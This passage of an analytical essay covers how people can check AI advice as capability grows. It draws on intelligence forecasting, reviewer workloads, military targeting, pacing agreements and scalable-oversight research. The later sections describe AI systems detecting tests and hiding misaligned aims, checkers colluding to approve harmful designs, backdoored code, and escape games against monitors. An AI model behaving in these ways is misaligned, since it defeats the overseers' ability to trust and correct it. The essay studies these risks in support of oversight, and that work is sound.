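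Yet most intelligence services still don't keep such scores, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). They also found that the Canadian forecasts lost much of their accuracy if readers relied on their own interpretation of words like "likely". They recommend that analysts give readers the numbers.

### Whether failure is inevitable

In 1978 the political scientist Richard Betts argued that no reform would end intelligence failures, because the evidence on important questions is usually ambiguous and busy leaders read it in the light of what they already believe. He thought the worst failures came more often from leaders' decisions than from analysts' reports. He also argued that each remedy creates its own problem. An agency that warns of war whenever the odds reach 10% will miss fewer wars than one that waits for 50%, but most of its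 warnings will be false, and leaders will stop listening. Colleagues come to see a permanent devil's advocate as a ritual and ignore the objections. He therefore wanted leaders to assume in their planning that their intelligence would sometimes be wrong.

Several scholars thought this too pessimistic. Ariel Levite (1987) compared Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had learned of the Japanese plan and the navy was waiting. He concluded that good enough information can prevent surprise. His argument is fair for secrets, but codebreaking cannot reveal a decision that nobody has made yet. In 2007 Amy Zegart blamed the failure to prevent the 2001 attacks largely on faults in how the CIA and FBI were organised. The CIA, for example, knew about two of the future hijackers long before it put them on a watchlist, a step that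 required no great insight into their intentions.

Tetlock and Mellers's argument suggests another answer, though they weren't writing about Betts. An agency criticized for missing a war usually just warns more often, which means fewer missed threats but more false alarms. An agency that scores its forecasts and tests its methods can learn to tell real threats from false ones better, and so make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Betts never denied that reforms could help a little. The disagreement is about how much they can help, and nobody has scored enough forecasts about wars to settle it.

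Betts's recommendation also applies to AI advice. The minister can't check whether the advisor is right about the neighbour, but she can compare how much harm each choice would do if it were wrong. If the advisor says the neighbour is bluffing, she might still keep some troops near the border, but too few to look like a threat. This protects her only against errors she has thought of, and the most cautious choice isn't always available.

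### Applying the rules to an AI advisor

In some ways these rules are easier to apply to an AI than to people. Many analysts have resisted giving numerical probabilities for decades, but a government can instruct an AI advisor to attach one to every forecast. It can also require the advisor to state in advance what would count as the forecast coming true, which would leave fewer forecasts that nobody can score. When forecasts depend on which policy the government chooses, somebody would have to record the choice and score only the forecasts whose conditions were met.

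The minister should ask the advisor to state its confidence separately and list what the judgement rests on. A bare "high confidence" is another claim she can't check, but her officials can look into a statement like "this rests on two sources, and one of them is a defector".

It is less clear how an AI advisor can show dissent. Someone could ask it the same question 50 times and look at the range of answers, much as Sherman Kent compared the answers of his board members. But the range would mostly show how random one model's answers are, whereas the Energy Department's experts disagreed about Iraq's aluminium tubes because they knew things that other analysts didn't.

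Kent could also learn something by asking each member what odds he had meant. When someone asks an AI system why it chose a phrase the day before, it writes a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with how it chose the phrase. Questioning an analyst about his sources works partly because he remembers meeting them, or knows who did. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their sources and methods, but it doesn't mention AI. An analyst who includes a paragraph written by a language model can list the documents the model read, but can't say much about why the model gave one of them more weight than another.

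Analysts also answer for their work. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the Canadian analysts were careful, and perhaps too cautious, because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers. Training could make an AI advisor cautious too, but unlike an analyst, it has no career to lose if its warnings prove false.

The comparison is also limited because the directive forbids analysts to shape their judgements to favour a policy, and by tradition they leave the choice of policy to others. An analyst tells the minister how the neighbour would probably react if her country joined the alliance. An AI advisor that recommends joining has also made value judgements that intelligence services leave to ministers. The minister could ask the AI only for analysis, though it would still choose what to include.

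None of these rules was designed to catch an analyst who was trying to mislead. Ana Montes, the leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from the mid-1980s until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. Her colleagues reviewed her work for years and thought highly of it. In 1998 she helped write a report that concluded Cuba was hardly a military threat to the United States. Many experts who had never met her agreed, and the conclusion may well have been correct. Investigators caught her through evidence about her travel, purchases and communications, not by finding a flaw in her analysis.

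## When decisions come faster than checks

Ana Montes's colleagues had years to find a flaw in her analysis, and even the rushed American estimate of Iraq's weapons took nearly three weeks. Many decisions allow far less time, and an AI advisor can write more in a few minutes than a department can read in a day.

People can check everything an advisor tells them only if two conditions hold. The first is that one check fits inside the decision window. If a check takes time $t$ from start to finish and the window lasts $W$, then

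$$t \le W.$$

The second is that recommendations don't arrive faster than people can check them. If the advisor makes $n$ recommendations a day, each check takes $h$ hours of a reviewer's time, and the reviewers can work $C$ hours a day between them, then

$$nh \le C.$$

Checking can fall behind decisions because each check takes too long or because there is too little checking capacity. A laboratory test that takes six weeks is too slow for someone who must decide on Friday, and hiring more technicians won't help her. A planning office that has a year to decide each application has plenty of time to check any one of them, but will still fall behind if applications arrive faster than its staff can read them.

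### Forty recommendations a day

Suppose an AI advisor vets public contracts for the minister's department. It makes 40 recommendations a day, and an official needs two hours to check each one. The department has six reviewers who each work eight hours a day, so they can check 24 recommendations. The other 16 either go unchecked or wait.

If recommendations wait for review, the queue grows by 16 a day. After $t$ working days, a new recommendation has $16t$ others ahead of it, and at 24 a day the reviewers will reach it in $16t/24$ days. If the department must answer each supplier within three days, recommendations that arrive after the middle of the fifth day will miss the deadline. The delay comes from the shortage of reviewers, since each check still takes only two hours.

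The department could instead check only selected contracts, check them faster or hire more people. To compare these options with invented figures, suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong and that a two-hour check catches 80% of errors. Ten of the 40 contracts are large, and a missed error costs \$1 million on a large contract and \$50,000 on a small one.

| Method | Contracts checked each day | Expected loss per day |
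|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | \$1,150,000 |
| Random sample | 24 of 40 | \$598,000 |
| Faster review with an AI assistant, catching 50% of errors | All 40 | \$575,000 |
| Large contracts first | All 10 large, 14 of 30 small | \$294,000 |
| Four more reviewers | All 40 | \$230,000 |

A random sample wastes effort on small contracts, but it gives the department a fair estimate of how often the advisor is wrong. It also prevents the advisor from predicting which answers people will read.

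Checking the large contracts first is almost as good as hiring four more people, as long as somebody knows which decisions matter most. Price can be a poor guide, because a cheap contract might be for the software that stores every hospital's records. The department may be tempted to let the advisor sort the contracts. If it does, and the one large contract a day with an error always ends up in the small pile, the expected loss is about \$705,000, which is worse than with a random sample. The missorting could be accidental, because a system that misunderstands a contract may also misjudge its importance.

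Reviewers can check all 40 only if the AI assistant cuts each review from two hours to 72 minutes. If they then catch half the errors, the department does slightly better than it would by checking a random sample. To match the results of checking the largest contracts first, they would have to catch about 74%. They may not catch that many, because a second model often makes the same mistakes as the first.

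Hiring more reviewers is the safest method, but a department that doubles its use of the advisor will need 20 instead of 10, and there may not be enough good ones. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a "missing junior loop": people learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, and firms now give those parts to AI.

### Why rivals check less

The department has no competitor, so it can at least take its time. Suppose two companies are competing for \$100 million of business. If they move at the same speed, they split it equally. If only one skips its checks, it moves faster and takes \$80 million, but its unchecked errors cost it \$20 million. The table shows the payoffs in millions, with company A's first.

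| | B checks | B skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **A skips checks** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns \$10 million more by skipping checks, whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn \$30 million each. If both had checked, they would have earned \$50 million each.

Skipping checks pays only if the gain from moving first, $g$, exceeds the damage a company's own unchecked errors do to it, $d$. Here $g$ is \$30 million and $d$ is \$20 million. If $d$ were \$40 million, a company that skipped its checks against a careful rival would earn \$40 million instead of \$50 million, and self-interest would lead both companies to check. This holds only if each company expects to bear the damage itself, and soon. A manager who will have left before a pension scheme runs out of money may ignore that damage.

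An enforceable agreement can also change the companies' incentives. Skipping checks is worth \$10 million to either company, so the expected penalty must be larger than that to deter violations. If inspectors catch half the violations, the fine has to exceed \$20 million.

The dilemma is also weaker when people can reverse their decisions. If customers can easily switch to the slower company later, moving first might gain only \$10 million, and checking is more profitable. If the careless company can cheaply undo its errors, skipping checks is still more profitable, but neither company loses much by it.

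Catalini and colleagues describe the AI arms race between countries in a similar way. They measure a country's security as

$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j,$$

where $m_i$ is its own AI capability, $m_j$ is its rival's, and $\psi$ is how much the rival's capability threatens it. A country that slows down alone to make its AI safer loses security. If $\psi$ is 1 and both slow down equally, neither loses any. The formula has no term for the harm a country's own AI might do to it, so slowing down alone always looks like a mistake. Catalini and his co-authors justify this by saying that governments see defeat by a rival as immediate and losing control of their own AI as a distant risk. This is plausible, but a government that expected its own errors to hurt it within months would reason differently.

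### Eighty-six seconds

The pressure to decide quickly is strongest in war. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American military used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to find and rank targets. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If checking each target took ten minutes, 1,000 a day would require about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would require about 104.

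A widely cited figure for the war is 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, which leaves roughly 86 seconds for each decision, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. That calculation divides one day by 1,000, as if a single person made every decision in turn. Twenty teams working round the clock would have about 29 minutes per strike. The figure can therefore be used to work out how many reviewers such a tempo requires, but not how long any one decision could have waited. The tempo may also have been unusual, since the Pentagon counted just over 2,000 targets in the first four days of the campaign, or about 500 a day, according to Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*.

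There are signs that people checked less as the pace rose. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media about an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had picked each target. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing that September that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She argued that an approval button doesn't prove that the person pressing it is in control.

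American officials reply that people make every lethal decision. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law holds commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process the military may use AI. One targeter's story and one witness's opinion don't show how common unexamined approval is. The share of recommendations that commanders reject after reviewing them would be better evidence.

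Singh reports that nobody has established whether AI played any part in the war's most notorious error, an American strike in February that hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media said the strike killed at least 168 children. A former defence official said somebody should have flagged the school beforehand. If it had been on target lists for years, as he said it might have been, the military had years to check it.

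Some targeting questions would be hard to settle even with more time. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical commander who is responsible for many deaths and is also in secret ceasefire talks. He is about to leave a compound near a site of great cultural importance, and nobody knows where he will go next. A lawyer can say whether a strike would be legal, but whether to strike also depends on how much the talks are worth. An AI advisor could still help by making sure the officer who decides knows about the talks.

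Language models have also played national leaders in simulated crises. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 games in which three recent models faced each other as nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. The models wrote about 780,000 words to explain 329 turns. An official reading 250 words a minute would need nine or ten minutes to read the reasoning for each turn before starting to check it. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that five older models also tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict.

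These are games, and a model may play more recklessly when nothing is at stake. The models were also making decisions rather than advising someone. But if a model shows the same tendency when advising, the only safeguard in a crisis may be an official who has ten minutes to read its argument for escalating.

### Firms that skip the check

In Catalini and colleagues' economic model, a firm can safely hand a task to AI if the AI does it for less than a person's wage and checking the work costs less than the firm is willing to spend on checking. AI is quickly becoming cheaper than people at more tasks, but checking still depends on scarce human experts. Firms are then tempted to use AI for work they can't afford to check.

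More experienced reviewers don't necessarily make checking cheaper. If one reviewer has twice another's experience and works twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, each of her checks costs 40% more. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to ration such reviewers and to check samples instead of everything. They think advice on corporate strategy and economic policy is mostly too expensive to check at all. An expert who approves a ten-year plan also accepts responsibility for how it turns out, so she charges for more than the time she spends reading it.

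That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that the effort needed for a check is proportional to how long the result takes to appear. An expert can find a bad assumption in a ten-year plan in an afternoon, so partial checks may take much less effort than the model implies.

The argument about liability is more convincing. Suppose a check costs \$300 and prevents \$500 of harm on average. If a firm has to pay for only 40% of the harm, checking saves it only \$200 in liability, so it doesn't check. It will check once it has to pay for more than 60%. Strict liability or compulsory insurance can therefore increase checking without anyone having to inspect the advice.

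In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports that Christian Catalini cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. American share prices fell about 9% in a day, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another faster than any person could follow. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation.

It is an imperfect precedent for AI advice, since no person approved the individual trades. The damage also appeared at once, and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The paper uses slower cases: the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 crisis, and thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects it had not been properly tested for. Bad strategic advice is more likely to resemble these, because many people may have acted on it before the harm appears.

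### Slower decisions, rules and reversible choices

During the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and regulators later introduced broader trading halts. These pauses work because the exchange stops everyone at once, so nobody loses by waiting. But a commander who pauses alone may lose the target. Slowing down therefore works only if the rival can't exploit the delay or somebody can stop both sides.

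A longer deadline doesn't fix a shortage of reviewers, either. If the minister's department gave itself 15 working days to answer suppliers instead of three, the wait in its queue would exceed the new deadline in the fifth week.

A second remedy is to check beforehand. War on the Rocks gives the example of automated air defences, which can fire without waiting for a person, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. People can test such limits for months. A military could also check its existing target lists in peacetime. At two hours each, 2,000 targets would take 100 people one 40-hour week. Checking beforehand works only if people can foresee the situation and the facts stay true, and a barracks may become a school. A useful rule would therefore require a new check of any target that nobody has checked for, say, six months.

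Rules also have to specify what happens when nobody can finish a check in time. Catalini and colleagues recommend that AI systems then fall back on a cautious default. For the department, that could mean not signing the contract, but for an air defence crew, not firing may be the more dangerous choice.

Somebody who must act before checking can also choose the option that is easier to undo. The department could sign one-year contracts instead of ten-year ones, probably at a higher price, and review them later. But someone still has to do the reviews. At 16 unchecked contracts a day over 250 working days, 4,000 contracts will be waiting by the end of the first year, which is 8,000 hours of work. If nobody does it and the contracts renew automatically, the decisions will stand unchecked even though the department could have reversed them.

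An article in War on the Rocks proposes that militaries keep the pace of decisions but improve the checks, by using a second AI system to challenge each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The second system could bring up facts that a hurried officer would miss. The article acknowledges that this approach would almost certainly mean placing more trust in AI than governments are comfortable with.

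### Agreeing on a pace

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that AI companies face the prisoner's dilemma themselves. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki and Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were asking for the means to slow down if it became necessary. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately in a letter on the New York State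 Assembly's website (2026).

That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should now slow the rate at which their models improve. He thought that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can see whether it keeps its safety commitments.
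2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

The first step provides the inspectors that any agreement needs. Anthropic committed to it alone, and Amodei reported in November that it had begun (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Evaluators can report a violation, but they can't fine anyone, so an agreement would also need a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it. Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

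The third step is the hardest. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, China would gain the advantage of moving first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. China seems to have little reason to join an agreement on those terms. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

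The companies may not all mean the same thing by pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the proposal and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Each company could then still use its strongest models internally, including to build the next ones. In his November essay, Amodei therefore asked for legislation that sets speed limits on AI that improves itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front pushes its rivals to race.

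An agreement like this would delay more powerful advisors and give people time to build better checks for them, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of advice coming from existing models. The minister's department could go from 40 recommendations a day to 400 next week without anyone training a new model, and an army could increase its targets in the same way. To limit that, governments would have to agree on how fast they may act on AI advice. Evaluators can work inside the few companies that build the strongest models, but no army is likely to let a rival's inspectors into its command posts during a war.

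## The capability level at which advice must rest on trust

More reviewers, longer deadlines and slower rivals help people check advice they are able to judge. But an advisor may eventually become so capable that no number of reviewers could judge its advice before a decision is due. That point is different for each kind of advice, though people often talk about it as a single point that AI will pass.

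The proof checker Lean checks every proof the same way, so the author's ability doesn't matter as long as people can read the formal statement. At the other extreme, advice on whether to join an alliance rested on trust long before AI, because ministers have never been able to verify an ambassador's opinion that the other members would fight.

Advice on a software patch, a budget or a research plan must rest on trust once the AI is so capable that even the best check people can finish before the decision misses too many errors for what is at stake. This threshold is therefore lower for a patch in a power station than for the same patch on a hobby website.

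### How a check stops working

An advisor may become better at a task than the person who checks it, but that person may still be able to check the work, just as spectators can follow a match they couldn't play. A clearer sign that advice must rest on trust is that the checker's vetoes do more harm than good. Suppose an official overrules the advisor on 50 of 500 yes-or-no questions, and the answers later become known. If the advisor was right on 35 of the 50, she replaced 35 right answers with wrong ones and corrected 15. Her department would have done better without her vetoes, although it might still want her to check for sabotage, which 500 ordinary questions may not contain.

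An advisor may also become better at persuading than the checker is at judging. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, about 71% of those she accepts will be right. If a more persuasive advisor gets her to accept 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the figure falls to 51%, and her approval is almost no evidence that an answer is right. Researchers can test for this by having an AI system argue for both right and wrong answers to questions whose answers they know. Some readers are already close to this point, since Fan and colleagues found that people who relied on an AI's explanations trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones.

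The advisor's reasons may depend on ideas that people don't have. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that thirteenth-century people shown a correct design for an air conditioner wouldn't have understood why the air comes out cold, because they didn't know the physics. They could still have built one and felt the air, so incomprehensible reasons matter most when nobody can test the advice. Researchers could check whether experts understand the advisor's explanation by asking them to predict the result of a slightly different experiment. If they do no better than experts who haven't seen the explanation, they haven't learned anything useful from it.

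An advisor may be able to tell when people are testing it. Tests of its honesty then show only how it behaves in tests. This ability is hard to observe directly because, as Yudkowsky points out, a system that understands its situation can hide that it does. Examiners could measure it indirectly by mixing 500 real questions from officials with 500 invented ones and asking a different model of similar ability to sort them. If that model sorts 90% of them correctly, the examiners should assume that the advisor could too.

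These failures affect some kinds of advice much more than others.

| Kind of advice | Best check | What would defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | A formal statement too complicated for anyone to understand |
| Software patch | Tests and review by programmers | Flaws that reviewers miss even when a colleague has planted them |
| Three-month forecast | Waiting for the outcome | An advisor with enough influence to make its forecasts come true |
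| Research plan | Experiments on parts of the plan | Experts who can't tell good plans from persuasive ones |
| Joining an alliance | Reading the treaty and the budgets | Nothing further, since the main question already rests on trust |

### Whether people could check a decisive plan

Yudkowsky doubts that people could check the plans that matter most. He is concerned with what he calls a pivotal act, a single action big enough to protect the world from all the dangerous AI systems that would otherwise follow. His argument runs roughly as follows:

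1. If people knew how to carry out such an act, they could do it now, without AI.
2. A plan that they couldn't have made themselves must use something the AI knows and they don't.
3. People who lack this knowledge can't work out everything the plan would do.

In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human checking alone cannot make an AI's world-saving plan safe. He adds that if people can fully understand an AI's plans beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field, since they couldn't be that sure even of the plans of an equally clever human who was trying to fool them.

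The first premise is doubtful. People often know how to do something but lack the labour, and an AI system could help by doing a hundred years of familiar work in a month. The third premise is stronger, but an AI can explain what it knows, and people can then test it, just as they can test the factors of a huge number even if they couldn't have found those factors themselves.

Yudkowsky's demand that people foresee *all* the effects of a plan is stricter than anything we ask of human plans. It is reasonable only if the plan's author may be hiding something, because such an author can put the harm wherever nobody will look. Even honest mistakes can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

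Paul Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called the claim that people couldn't check such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", partly because he thinks checking is much easier than producing in research and development. His more important objection is that no single act has to be pivotal, because AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research, convincing demonstrations of the risk, and taking up opportunities that a hostile system could otherwise have used to grow. People might be able to check each of these even if they couldn't check one enormous plan.

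Christiano also expects AI to become useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Systems that can suggest ideas and spot problems with them should arrive well before systems that can double the pace of AI research, and those should in turn be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. He doesn't think a dangerous system could easily hide its abilities until it was ready to act, because training constantly rewards models for impressive results. By the time a system can design molecular machines, people will have seen earlier systems do something slightly less impressive.

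The two men disagree mainly about whether AI can do enough checkable work before its work becomes uncheckable. Events since 2022 favour Christiano's view that useful, checkable work comes first, since models have improved in many steps and researchers have used each generation. It is less clear that checked contributions add up to a safe result, because reviewers may still miss what the research as a whole has left out.

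Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if extremely powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. He also thinks the time between weak and very strong systems could be short, so on his view too, human checks may be of much use for only a few years.

### Measuring oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much harder oversight gets as AI systems pull ahead of their overseers. They treated it as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. They gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If these ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

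$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. It wins about 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9% when it is 400 points behind, and 1% when it is 800 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They assumed that a model needs some minimum general ability to play a game at all, and that its skill then rises in a straight line with general ability until it levels off, as it does for perfect players of noughts and crosses. They estimated how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini was 400 points ahead in general ability, a gap at which voters should prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

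| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The more interesting result is that skills improved at different rates. In Mafia, models got better at detecting lies faster than they got better at telling them. In debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning.

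In the code game, the attackers improved much faster than the Guards, but mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to spot. If such differences hold outside these games, oversight won't fail at a single level of capability, because each kind of check will fail at its own rate.

The estimates in the table already allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one, and so on, and every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, but must oversee one 500 points more capable. Suppose also that skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability. With a single step, the Guard is 300 points behind and succeeds about 15% of the time. With one model in between, each of the two Guards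 is 50 points behind and has a 43% chance, so both succeed about 18% of the time. A second model in between makes each step easier, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

Developers would also have to repeat this for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues show that if every failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure shrinks exponentially with the number of generations. For example, if each generation has a 10% chance of failure and a new one arrives every four months, the chance that people are still in control falls below half after about 26 months.

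The figures in the table are not forecasts. The researchers told the models to misbehave rather than testing models that had learned to do so in training. The games were simple, Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which style people like, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the fitted lines continue. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the Guards, all of them AI models, were loyal. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced systems could instead make deals in which a checker approves a harmful design in return for a share of the gains.

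The method is more useful than the numbers. A developer could plant faults in its own models' work every few months and plot how many its reviewers catch, which would show whether the models were approaching the level at which reviewers can no longer reliably check their code. Nobody can make the same plot for advice on alliances, because there is no way to tell whether the reviewers judged the advice correctly.

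### Where systems stood in late 2026

In late 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought that models had not yet reached the level at which people must take their advice on trust. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that people could understand what current models were doing by reading the records of their work directly. It sometimes helped to have another model read the records too, but he attributed this to their length rather than their difficulty. The misbehaviour researchers had found was also easy to recognise. Models wrote down their bad reasons, and researchers could provoke the misbehaviour with invented scenarios.

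Hubinger didn't expect this to last. He already saw signs that models were getting better at telling when people were evaluating them, and he thought more capable models would learn to play different characters. Training may lead a weak model to act like a science fiction villain, because it can imitate one well enough to succeed. A stronger model can work out how a real superintelligence would probably behave and imitate that instead. If the superintelligence it imitated were misaligned, it would hide its aims far better than a fictional villain.

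Hubinger's judgement was about whether people could tell what a model had done, such as whether it had cheated on a test. A minister could read the full record of her AI advisor's work, confirm that it had read the treaty and compared the budgets, and still not know whether it was right that the treaty's members would fight. A model can therefore be within the range Hubinger describes even though its strategic advice is far beyond what people can check.

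Developers' own figures suggest that AI has since taken on much more research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, among four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, over half still required people to intervene.

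In the same month, Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate who had led what.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Longer tasks are hard to produce because somebody has to work for weeks to confirm that each one is possible and how long it takes. METR's measurements have therefore become least precise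 while the companies' own measurements show rapid change.

All these figures describe how much the systems can do, which matters for the first kind of failure, when the advisor outperforms its checker. They don't show whether Claude's supervisors would notice a serious mistake in the 26% of the work it leads. Anthropic could test this by planting serious mistakes in that work.

### Handing over on purpose

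Some researchers expect people to lose the ability to check advanced AI and have tried to work out how to rely on it safely. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how a developer might justify releasing a powerful system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, and several British industries already use them. They discuss four kinds of argument:

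1. Inability: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
2. Control: the system might be able to, but the restrictions around it prevent this.
3. Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
4. Deference: credible AI advisors say that the system is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on different safety arguments as their systems become more powerful. One of these is deference to AI advisors, which requires advisors that judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers and can be counted on to give their real judgement. Showing this takes an argument that the advisors are trustworthy, and Clymer and colleagues say the most promising such arguments will probably require fundamental research advances. Deference still requires trust, but it may let people trust one well-studied advisor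 instead of every new system.

Developers could also start deferring to AI without deciding to. Suppose a company's AI agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. If a person can check each one in a tenth of that time, the company needs 500 full-time reviewers. With 50, it checks a tenth of the work and approves the rest unread. If the company would act the same way without those 50, it is already deferring to its agents.

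In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that developers should deliberately choose when to let AI systems do nearly all the work of building safer successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. They think it is safest to do this with systems only slightly above the minimum capability required, and with quality of thought no better than that of the best human experts.

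Their main reason for preferring weaker systems is that these are less likely to be scheming. Weaker systems are also easier to oversee on any given task and would do less damage if stolen. Systems only as capable as top experts might still work more than 30 times as fast as those experts. Once in charge, they could do the equivalent of years of research on whether to hand over to a more capable system.

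Greenblatt and Stastny set demanding conditions:

- The systems must not be scheming, and must accept correction and shutdown through official channels.
- They must do careful work even on confusing questions where nobody can check the result.
- They must have good judgement in fields where feedback is poor or doesn't exist.
- They must keep these qualities while thousands of copies work for months with little human contact.

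People would keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how the world should be governed. As a rough standard, the systems should do as well as a diverse group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers. Greenblatt and Stastny admit that nobody really knows what standard would be enough.

The essay relies on the hope of a "Basin of Good Deference". If the first systems are good enough, they will make their successors better, and small faults will shrink from one generation to the next. The obvious objection is that the first systems have to learn good judgement from people who can't reliably tell good alignment arguments from bad ones. If those people's mistakes shape the training, the systems may pass them on. As a partial answer, the essay suggests testing different ways of reasoning on questions with known answers, but it accepts that some errors would remain.

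Greenblatt and Stastny also mostly set aside scheming and models that behave differently because they know they are being tested. They think these problems must be solved separately before behavioural tests can show much. So their tests work only if the advisor hasn't crossed the test-detection threshold, or doesn't act on what it detects. Even then, the tests would have to measure how the systems handle tasks that nobody can check, at a scale too large to try even once.

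### When an early handover makes sense

People might lose control to AI systems if they hand work over to them, but they might otherwise fail to deal in time with an outside danger, such as a reckless rival. Suppose a responsible developer is three months ahead of its competitors, and dealing with the danger would take human researchers 25 years. The developer would need to work a hundred times as fast to finish within its lead. If methods such as debate let people supervise ten times as much work, the job would still take two and a half years.

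The table gives invented chances of disaster for three options and adds them up, ignoring any overlap.

| Option | Loss of control | Outside danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep checking everything | 2% | 40% | 42% |
| Hand over soon, to a weaker system | 12% | 10% | 22% |
| Wait and hand over to a stronger system | 25% | 8% | 33% |

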